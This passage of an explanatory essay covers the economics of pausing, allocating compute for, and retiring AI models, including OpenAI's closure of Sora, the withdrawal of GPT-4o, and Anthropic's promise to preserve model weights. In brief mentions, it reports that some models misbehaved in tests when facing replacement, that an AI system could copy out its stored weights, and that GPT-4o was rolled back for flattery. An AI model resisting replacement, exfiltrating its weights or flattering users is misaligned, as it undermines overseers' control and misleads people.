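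Rough estimates can still settle some decisions. If every plausible estimate of p in the two-week example lay between 2% and 20%, the developer should pause, and a more exact figure would not change that. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 5%, the formula would not give a clear answer, and the developer should look for a cheaper test or a partial stop.

### Extreme and irreversible harm

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also estimated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the event would cost tens of trillions. If the harm were $20 trillion, the two-week pause would break even at a probability of about 1 in 54,000. Anthropic thinks a new pathogen could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, which would lower the break-even probability to about 1 in 540,000. No test or expert can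 distinguish a risk that small from zero, so the formula would support a pause on almost any suspicion.

This calculation does not imply that a developer should pause forever, because p is the probability of a harm that stopping would prevent. A two-week pause usually reduces the total risk from AI only slightly. The developer has to say what it would find or fix in that time, and has to do so again for a second pause.

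A long or permanent stop can prevent more harm than a short pause, but it also costs far more. If a year's delay in AI development cost the world $1 trillion in lost growth and delayed medical advances, it would break even if it had a 5% chance of preventing a $20 trillion harm. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether the danger is above or below a figure like that. The calculation is therefore most useful for short pauses, whose costs a company can roughly estimate. Money is also a poor measure of deaths, so health agencies often use a cost per year of healthy life instead.

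The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more later, keeping the other choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average outcomes leaves out. For an AI developer, the clearest example of an irreversible choice is releasing a model's weights. Suppose a hidden defect would eventually cause $50 billion of harm, but a developer running the model on its own servers would notice and withdraw it after $5 billion. The pause before release would break even at a 7.3% chance of a defect for the closed model and a 0.73% chance for the open one. A developer should therefore be much quicker to delay an open release, even if both models have the same defect.

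### When other people bear the harm

The developer that counts only its own tenth of the harm would not stop until the chance of disaster reached 7.3%, ten times the threshold when everyone's harm is counted. Companies can be in this position because they can't lose more than they own. Insurance could in principle make up some of the difference, since a large premium would make the company pay for the risk in advance. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers might not cover catastrophic events, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. Victims and taxpayers would bear most of the remaining loss.

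The developer may also count costs that are not losses to society. If it falls behind and its customers buy an equally good model from a rival, its $300 million loss is the rival's gain. Only the $67 million of wasted compute would then be a loss to society, and the break-even probability for society would be 0.13%. For any chance of harm between 0.13% and 7.3%, the developer would continue although society would be better off if it stopped.

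Stopping can also cause losses for people outside the company, as it did for the users of Fable 5. If a delayed model would have helped hospitals or security teams, society's loss could exceed the company's, and the break-even probability for society would rise.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not settle how they should be distributed. A release could pass a cost-benefit test because it is worth $2 billion to customers and shareholders and causes $1 billion of expected harm, even if the people harmed never used the product and receive no compensation. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question, so a company that publishes such a calculation should report who gains and who loses as well as the total.

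### How far Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh benefits

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. The policy does not set a level of risk at which the answer would be no. The first report, in February, included a section on the benefits of being a leading AI company. The latest, from August, covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July.

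Anthropic uses a similar formula to analyse the risk of misalignment, in which a model does things its developers would not endorse. It multiplies the probability of a problem by the expected harm and by the share of the harm that its safeguards would not stop. It does this separately for known misalignment, for unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and for unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz agrees that the breakdown is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he does not see how anyone could measure the parts.

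Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers for the terms of this calculation. In its August report, it calls unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". It raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings can show that a risk is growing, but nobody can multiply them or compare them with a cost in dollars.

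The share that safeguards would stop is also uncertain. Anthropic disclosed that a mistaken label had let a contractor's traffic bypass its biological-weapons filters for almost a year. The lapse covered 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic worried most that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere, and Mowshowitz agreed. An estimate that assumes a filter is working can be wrong by a large factor if nobody has checked that the filter is running.

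Anthropic listed the benefits without adding them up. Mowshowitz's summary of the list includes the company's delay of Mythos Preview, its refusal to support mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws, its research on alignment and its openness about risks. Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. A news story on Webull, a share-trading platform, added that the company had acknowledged that this balance could shift as its systems grow more capable.

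Most of these are reasons for Anthropic to exist as a leading developer, and pausing one training run or withdrawing one model would weaken few of them. For instance, Anthropic could still support safety laws during a two-week pause. C in the formula includes only the losses from a particular stop, so the list does not establish whether any particular model should continue.

Anthropic decided not to release Model 2 but uses it internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The main benefit of using it internally is presumably faster research, and the risks include theft of the weights and harmful actions inside the company. None of the benefits that Mowshowitz lists is specific to Model 2.

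Anthropic acknowledged as a cost that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because competitors copy its models' output, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the industry. It did not estimate the size of this effect. Mowshowitz sees merit in some of the claimed benefits but thinks the company "cannot be objective" about the conclusion. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report and decide how to act on it. They also approve the company's earlier decisions, and Staw's students put more money into failing projects when they were in that position. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, have to approve the report too, but only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

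Outside reviewers have checked parts of the risk assessment. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a lighter review of the August report for METR, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. Mowshowitz summarised METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

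The benefits have had less scrutiny. When Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review, the reviewers must assess the company's information, reasoning and redactions. They must also say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk. They can dispute any key claim, including one about benefits, but their required tasks do not include estimating what the world would lose if a model were stopped.

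## Allocating compute and taking it away

The cost of a pause depends partly on what the idle chips could have earned elsewhere. Developers also weigh other uses for their chips when no system is dangerous. They rarely have enough chips for every customer, product and experiment, so they sometimes shut down a system that works and harms nobody.

### Where the compute goes

Some of the best public figures on compute allocation come from Anthropic's IPO filing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. The remaining $5.9 billion or more went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

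Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. These numbers are less reliable because they come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended.

| Developer and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
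| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | Up to 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Up to 34% |

OpenAI seems to have moved towards its users and Anthropic towards research, but the two companies may not classify their costs in the same way. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 and recorded $7.5 billion as cost of revenue. That looks far from an even split, but research spending includes salaries, and a company may record the cost of serving free users somewhere other than cost of revenue.

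None of these figures separates safety work from other research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

### The allocation rule

A developer with a fixed number of chips gets the most from them when the last accelerator-hour is worth the same in every use. If one more hour would be worth $3 in a coding product and $1 in a video product, moving an hour from video to coding gains $2. Each move tends to narrow the gap, because the developer serves the most valuable coding customers first and drops the least valuable video customers first.

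The rule compares the value of the last hour of compute in each use, so averages can mislead. A service may be very profitable overall while its last thousand chips only make replies slightly faster for non-paying users.

Suppose a service occupies 20,000 accelerators and earns $0.50 per accelerator-hour. If the developer could earn $3 per accelerator-hour by using the same chips in another product, it gives up $2.50 an hour on each chip, or $1.2 million a day across all of them. A manager who looked only at the service's accounts would see $240,000 a day in income and might find no reason to close the service.

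The best decision changes if the other product can use only 10,000 more chips. Suppose half of the service's chips serve paying customers and earn $0.90 an hour each, while the other half serve free users and earn $0.10 from advertising. The developer should move the chips that serve free users, which gains $2.90 an hour on each, or $696,000 a day in total. It should leave the other half with paying customers unless another use would earn more than $0.90.

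But the smaller service may not be viable. Engineers, content moderators and regular new models cost about the same however many people use the product. If they cost $80 million a year, or about $219,000 a day, the full service can cover them with the $240,000 it earns a day. The reduced service earns only $216,000 a day and can't, so the developer should close it and free the other 10,000 chips too. A product can also need a minimum number of users. A video-sharing social network, for instance, loses its appeal to paying customers if most other members leave.

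Real developers seldom know these values, because research pays off years later or never, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what research has to be worth. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it said that demand exceeded its compute. If one more dollar of serving would have earned as much as the average dollar, Anthropic was in effect betting that its last dollar of research would bring in at least $6.80 later. The true figure is probably lower, because the extra customers may well have been worth less than the average one and partners take a share of the revenue.

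By the same rule, a developer should rent more chips as long as an extra hour of chip time is worth more than its price. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The short-term compute cost significantly more than the company pays under its multi-year contracts.

### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, about six months after launching it as an app that reached the top of Apple's download chart. OpenAI gave little explanation beyond wanting to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, as a step towards better robots. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications,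 had reportedly told staff that month not to be distracted by "side quests", according to Malay Mail.

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account from inside the company, which several outlets relayed. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen from about a million to less than half that. Before the announcement, OpenAI had moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, which it wanted for coding and business products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* adds that OpenAI had copyright problems, worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand, and was under growing pressure from Anthropic. Futurism, also summarising the Journal, plays down the losses and the copyright claims and treats the chip shortage as the real reason.

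Running Sora day to day probably used a small part of OpenAI's chips. If Sora's whole loss went on accelerators at $2 an hour, it would have paid for about 21,000 of them, or roughly 1.2% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have saved more by not training the next model. Sora's best version ranked only 19th on one leaderboard of video generators, and its team had proposed training a successor. OpenAI decided that this would cost too much and gave up video generation altogether. A smaller Sora with an ageing model would have kept falling behind, so the realistic choice was between a large new investment and closure.

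Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether closing Sora was the better choice, because its revenue is uncertain. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*, put the app's lifetime revenue at $1.4 million to $2.1 million, about two days' losses. But most of Sora's revenue came through ChatGPT's paid plans, so that figure probably leaves out most of it. OpenAI would have had to guess how many subscribers paid for ChatGPT because of the videos.

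The closure also ended a December 2025 agreement under which Disney would license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, according to a source quoted by Axios. The $1 billion would have bought Disney a stake in OpenAI, so it was not lost income. OpenAI did lose the licence and a customer that wanted Sora's videos for its streaming service, and potential partners learned that OpenAI might drop a product three months after signing a deal around it.

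OpenAI published no criterion for any of this. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates and explains how to export videos, but gives no reason. There was little public warning either. According to the newsletter Sources, Simo had said seven weeks earlier that Sora was "really nailing creation", and the company had updated the product's content rules the day before it announced the closure. A company has some reason to keep such criteria private, because a published minimum number of users would let competitors judge how close a product was to closing. It could still share them with a partner such as Disney, which was planning three years ahead.

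### Stage gates for research

Stopping a project before the expensive part, as OpenAI did with its next video model, saves much more money than stopping it afterward. Many industries plan for this with stage gates, a method the management researcher Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s for new products. Managers divide a project into stages and fund one at a time. At each gate they compare the results with criteria they set beforehand, then decide whether to fund the next stage.

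AI developers can do a version of this by testing a design on a small model first. Epoch AI notes that people in the industry often call the experiments before a final training run "derisking runs". In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from runs that used no more than a thousandth of the compute.

Suppose a developer has ten designs for a new model, only one of which would work at full size, and a full-size run costs $200 million. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 runs on average and cost $1.1 billion. With gates, the developer could test all ten at $1 million each, run the best three at $20 million each, and then train the winner at full size. If the gates picked the right design, this would cost $270 million.

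| Gate | What the developer funds | Cost | What a design must show to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten tests at $1 million each | $10 million | It beats the current design at the same small size |
| 2 | Three runs at $20 million each | $60 million | Its advantage holds or grows as the model gets larger |
| 3 | One full training run | $200 million | Checks during the run stay close to the predicted results |

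A gate is worth having if it costs less than the waste it prevents on average. A $20 million test before a $200 million run pays for itself if it has more than a one in ten chance of stopping a worthless run.

Small tests also wrongly reject some designs that would have shown their value only at full size. The second gate in the example therefore uses the trend across several sizes instead of a single score. Even so, gates tend to favour ideas that give quick results, so basic research may need a separate budget without gates.

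Gates also make stopping the default. An ordinary project continues until someone argues for stopping it, and the sunk cost makes that argument unpopular. With gates, funding ends after each stage unless the team has met the criterion. A developer can add safety conditions to the same gates, so that a run needs both good results and adequate safeguards to continue.

These early decisions control most of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If so, a funder or board that reviewed only those runs would have missed the other nine-tenths.

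### OpenAI's 20% promise to its safety team

If a developer counts only its own profits when applying the allocation rule, safety research will get too little compute, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, who would otherwise bear most of the harm from an accident. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety is one way to correct for this.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

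Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. According to the same report, it was never clear whether OpenAI had promised 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end.

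Even on a generous reading, the compute OpenAI promised soon became a small share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600 chips, or 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The compute "secured" in July 2023 may have included capacity that suppliers had yet to deliver, which would raise the figure, but a fixed amount still becomes a smaller share of the total when a company quadruples its compute every year.

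In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment differently, writing that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version would grow with the company, but it covers far more kinds of work. For example, if a company monitored all its inference at the 20% overhead of OpenAI's new system, monitoring would take a sixth of the compute used for inference and monitoring combined. The company could then come close to a 20% target for its inference compute without doing any long-term research on controlling more intelligent systems. Outsiders have no public breakdown with which to check either version.

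Developers now mostly commit to activities, such as OpenAI's monitoring or Anthropic's risk reports, instead of shares of compute. Unlike a share, an activity automatically requires more resources as the work it covers grows. Activities are also easier to check, since an embedded evaluator can see whether a monitor is running. But they do not protect open-ended research, which can always be postponed. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic promise a minimum level of safety spending, which would address this.

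In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A target like this needs a timetable, a definition of safety work that a company cannot stretch, and an outside auditor. OpenAI's promise set an amount and a deadline, but the company's leaders still decided on each request for chips.

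### Britain's shelved computing projects

Governments also announce computing projects before they have set aside the money for them. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced. About £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh that could do a billion billion calculations per second. The other £500 million was to expand the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and small companies access to AI chips.

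Ministers said that the previous government had promised the projects without funding them. This budgetary criterion is simple to apply, but it does not separate useful projects from useless ones. Ministers did not publish an estimate of what the lost computing capacity would have been worth to researchers. They kept two smaller machines, in Bristol and Cambridge, that already had funding.

The government soon restored most of what it had shelved. In January 2025 it accepted the recommendations in an expert plan for AI and promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. That June it announced about £1 billion for the expansion and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Together these sums exceed the original £1.3 billion, although they fund different plans and run until 2030.

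The ten-month interruption probably cost less in Edinburgh than it might have, because the university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, which made restarting cheaper. In 2024 ministers announced no condition for restarting, so researchers who needed the machine could not tell whether to wait for it, rent chips elsewhere or move abroad.

### Contracts that make compute hard to give up

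A government can shelve a promise it has not funded, but a company that has signed a contract for compute usually has to pay. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, Rijo reports. It expects to spend nearly half of that before the end of 2030. The rest extends as far as 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time.

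| Supplier | Size of the deal | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | No, except on default |
| Google | About $121 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract; Anthropic owes a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract; Anthropic owes a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips |

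AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors, reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other three-quarters or so is more or less fixed. The next 12 months will cost about $70 billion, and the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

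These contracts do not make it harder to stop one system, because the company can give the chips to another project. But a company that slows down all its work has no other project that needs them. The $70 billion bill comes to more than $1.3 billion a week, and the company owes most of it even if the chips are idle. It could save some of the money by subletting chips if its contracts allow that, but only at the market price, which would probably fall if several large developers slowed down together.

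The contracts also force companies to decide early. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it is choosing now how much capacity it will have to fill in 2028. If demand is lower than expected, it will have to cut spending it is not contractually committed to, and safety research without a guaranteed budget would be one of the easier things to cut.

A developer can pay more for short-term compute so that it is free to stop. Suppose chips cost $2 an hour on a long contract and $3 an hour by the month. The long contract is cheaper for a developer that is certain to need the chips. If there is more than a one in three chance that it won't need them, because of weak demand or a safety pause, renting by the month is cheaper on average. If it could sublet unwanted chips for $1 an hour, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

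A developer could also negotiate the right to postpone deliveries during a safety pause. The exit terms that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic's contracts include no such right, and most of those terms apply only if the supplier fails to deliver. Suppliers would charge for the right because they borrow to build data centres and need predictable income. The developer would at least know in advance what it would cost to keep a general pause affordable.

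## Retiring models that people still use

Developers also free up chips by retiring old models that people still use. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, so it retires old models to make room for new ones.

The number of models matters because each one needs chips even when few people use it. Chips must hold a model's weights in memory to answer a request, so a company that offers a model at all hours has to keep some chips ready the whole time. Suppose the minimum is 200 accelerators at $2 an hour each, or about $3.5 million a year. With 100,000 regular users, the model costs $35 a year for each of them. If all but 1,000 move to a newer model, it costs $3,500 each. Engineers also have to keep the old model compatible with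 every change to the product and its safeguards.

### Notice periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Before retiring a model, a developer normally announces the retirement date and stops recommending the model, a step the industry calls deprecation. The warning is important to companies whose software uses the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, because their requests fail once the model is retired.

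The table compares the schedules for API customers from OpenAI (as of November 2026), Anthropic's *Model deprecations* (December) and Google's *Gemini deprecations* (June).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No fixed period; Google lists the earliest possible dates and promises advance notice of the exact one |
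| Replacement | Recommended for each model | Recommended for each model | Recommended for most models with a closing date |
| Reason | Only that newer models are safer and more capable | Capacity for new releases | None |
| Criterion for choosing which model to close | None | None | None |

OpenAI promises the longest notice but allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would close the API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. These appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, and OpenAI cited no safety or compliance problem in its schedule. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company was closing them "without required notice". Customers who trained their own versions of these models will lose those versions the same day.

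Anthropic normally gives about its minimum notice before retiring a model. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, while Claude Opus 3, whose retirement it announced in June 2025, got more than six months. Anthropic partly makes up for the short notice by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model. For example, it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

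The replacement a company recommends for a retiring model may itself close soon afterwards. In June, Google's schedule listed 24 June 2026 as the earliest closing date for its Imagen 4 image models. Google recommended two replacements, a preview model that could close on 25 June and another model that could close in October. A customer who followed this advice might have had to move twice in four months.

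API customers can therefore see roughly when a model will close, but not what would have kept it available. None of the companies says how few users or how high a cost per user would lead it to close a model.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users liked its warm manner, though OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

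On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without a transition period. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, saw an ethical difficulty in this. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be more careful with personal decisions, but people who relied on GPT-4o for advice about their lives had lost it without warning.

Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. But in late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

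On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users.

The 0.1% figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model for paying users (Keeman and Keeman, 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*), so if the figure was a share of all ChatGPT users, many of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. The share among paying users would have been a fairer measure, but OpenAI did not give it in the announcement.

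Most users had 15 days' notice. Organisations that had built custom versions of ChatGPT on GPT-4o could keep them until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice".

Software developers kept access to GPT-4o for much longer, since older versions remained in the API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version matching the one ChatGPT users knew, and that the newest version left dated from November 2024.

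### What studies of GPT-4o's users found

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user who had named the model wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that some of the anger came from how OpenAI removed the model. A company can change how it retires models more easily than it can keep every model running. However, the study cannot establish the cause, and its posts came from only 381 accounts.

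Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or answer quality, and 28% the lack of an equivalent substitute. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, so most protesters were arguing against switching models rather than planning to switch.

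Both samples consist of people who chose to protest in public. Even if every account in Wu's sample belonged to a daily user of GPT-4o, the sample would make up about 6% of Fortune's 100,000. The rest may have switched without much trouble, or been upset and posted nothing.

Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each. An automated tool gave each of the 2,100 replies a score out of 10.

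| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

GPT-5-mini was significantly better at noticing danger but significantly more willing to give advice that should come from a professional, while the differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

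The comparison does not settle whether users lost something. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own AI-based tool, and they tested GPT-5-mini, not the GPT-5.2 that OpenAI offered as GPT-4o's successor in ChatGPT. A new model can also be as empathetic as the old one and still feel like a stranger to someone who has talked to the old one every day for a year.

Research on companion apps suggests that losing an AI model can distress the people who use it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described separation distress, symptoms of depression and grief like that after a breakup. The evidence is mostly self-reported, so it cannot show how common these reactions are or how much of the distress existed before the change or loss.

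### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, three months after the first GPT-4o protests, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The promise holds for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. It said it would store the interview transcripts with a report on how people used the model.

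Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring a model. Users who value that model lose it, and researchers can no longer study it. Retirement also poses a safety risk, because some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page for people changing models.

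Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its Claude app, and to API customers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it chose this model because many users and researchers found its character unusually appealing. The company also gave Opus 3 an online newsletter, after the model's interview answers showed an interest in writing outside conversations with users. It planned weekly essays for at least three months, which staff review and post but do not edit.

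When Anthropic decided to keep Opus 3, it repeated that it could not afford to keep every model running, and it did not commit to treating other models the same way. It has retired seven more models since then. Its stated reasons for keeping Opus 3 would be hard to apply to another model, because it gave no figures for how many users a model needs or how attached they must be.

### Whether stored weights benefit the model

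Anthropic's argument about model welfare is precautionary. It says nobody can rule out that Claude has interests, though it does not claim that Claude does. Storing the weights is cheap and keeps the option of running the model again. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, reports that three AI models estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year. These are rough guesses, but even a cost a thousand times higher would be trivial for a large developer.

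Meditations on Digital Minds supports the promise as a precedent because it gets companies used to avoiding irreversible steps and treating AI systems cooperatively. But the paper doubts that storing weights would help a model that did have interests, because it is hard to identify who would benefit.

If the beneficiary is the model itself, which exists as long as someone has a copy of its weights, then storage would preserve it, but perhaps only in the way that keeping a dead person's DNA preserves the person. If a laboratory used the DNA to create a genetic twin who led a happy life, the dead person would not have survived. Weights differ from DNA because they encode a model's psychology as well as the recipe for it. The blog responds that if someone in a distant galaxy had your DNA and your psychology, that person's survival would still not be yours.

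The beneficiary might instead be the model as it runs on particular chips. Anthropic would then have to keep the model loaded on those chips, which would cost at least a million times more by the three AI models' estimates. Or the beneficiary might be a single conversation, which often runs on several machines in turn. Saving one copy of the weights would probably not preserve a conversation.

Storing a model's weights could still satisfy a preference to have them kept. But developers can train models to have many preferences, so it is unclear why they should create and satisfy this one. Meditations on Digital Minds suggests asking models in their interviews whether they want their weights kept, after explaining the arguments on each side. Some instances of Claude had already said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers are weak evidence, since Anthropic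 warns that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias them.

These doubts weaken the claim that storing a model protects its welfare, but they do less to weaken the overall case for storing it. Users and researchers may want the model back, and that alone could justify spending a few hundred dollars a year.

### When the weights are dangerous

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare argument seriously but thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and people have kept finding new ones months after a model came out. Anthropic might discover that a model already in use was extremely dangerous, for example because it could help make biological weapons. Even if Anthropic switched the model off, an outsider could steal the stored weights or an AI system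 could copy them out. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", and Anthropic would have to break its promise.

He also rejects preventing misbehaviour as a reason to keep weights. In his view, a company that adopts a policy because it fears provoking its AI should not have deployed that AI.

Anthropic's published commitment has no exception for dangerous models. Meditations on Digital Minds calls Häggström's concern fairly compelling and argues that a promise with a safety exception would be more credible than an absolute one. As a compromise, a reader of Häggström's post proposed that the company move the weights to a high-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and set a date for deletion.

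The break-even formula for a pause also applies here, with the value of the weights as the cost. Suppose losing access to the weights would cost researchers $10 million, and a theft would cause $50 billion of harm, half of which would happen anyway. Destroying the weights is worthwhile if the chance of such a theft is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Few companies could be confident that the chance is below this for weights on a connected server, but it might be for weights kept at an isolated site.

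A stored model also becomes less dangerous as other developers catch up, because stealing its weights is less useful when anyone can download a model that is just as good. That favours isolated storage with regular reviews over immediate destruction, unless the security of the storage site is in doubt. Destruction would also have to cover every copy, and deleting Anthropic's copy of a Claude model might not be enough, because Amazon and Google run Claude models on platforms with their own retirement schedules.

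### Criteria for retiring a model

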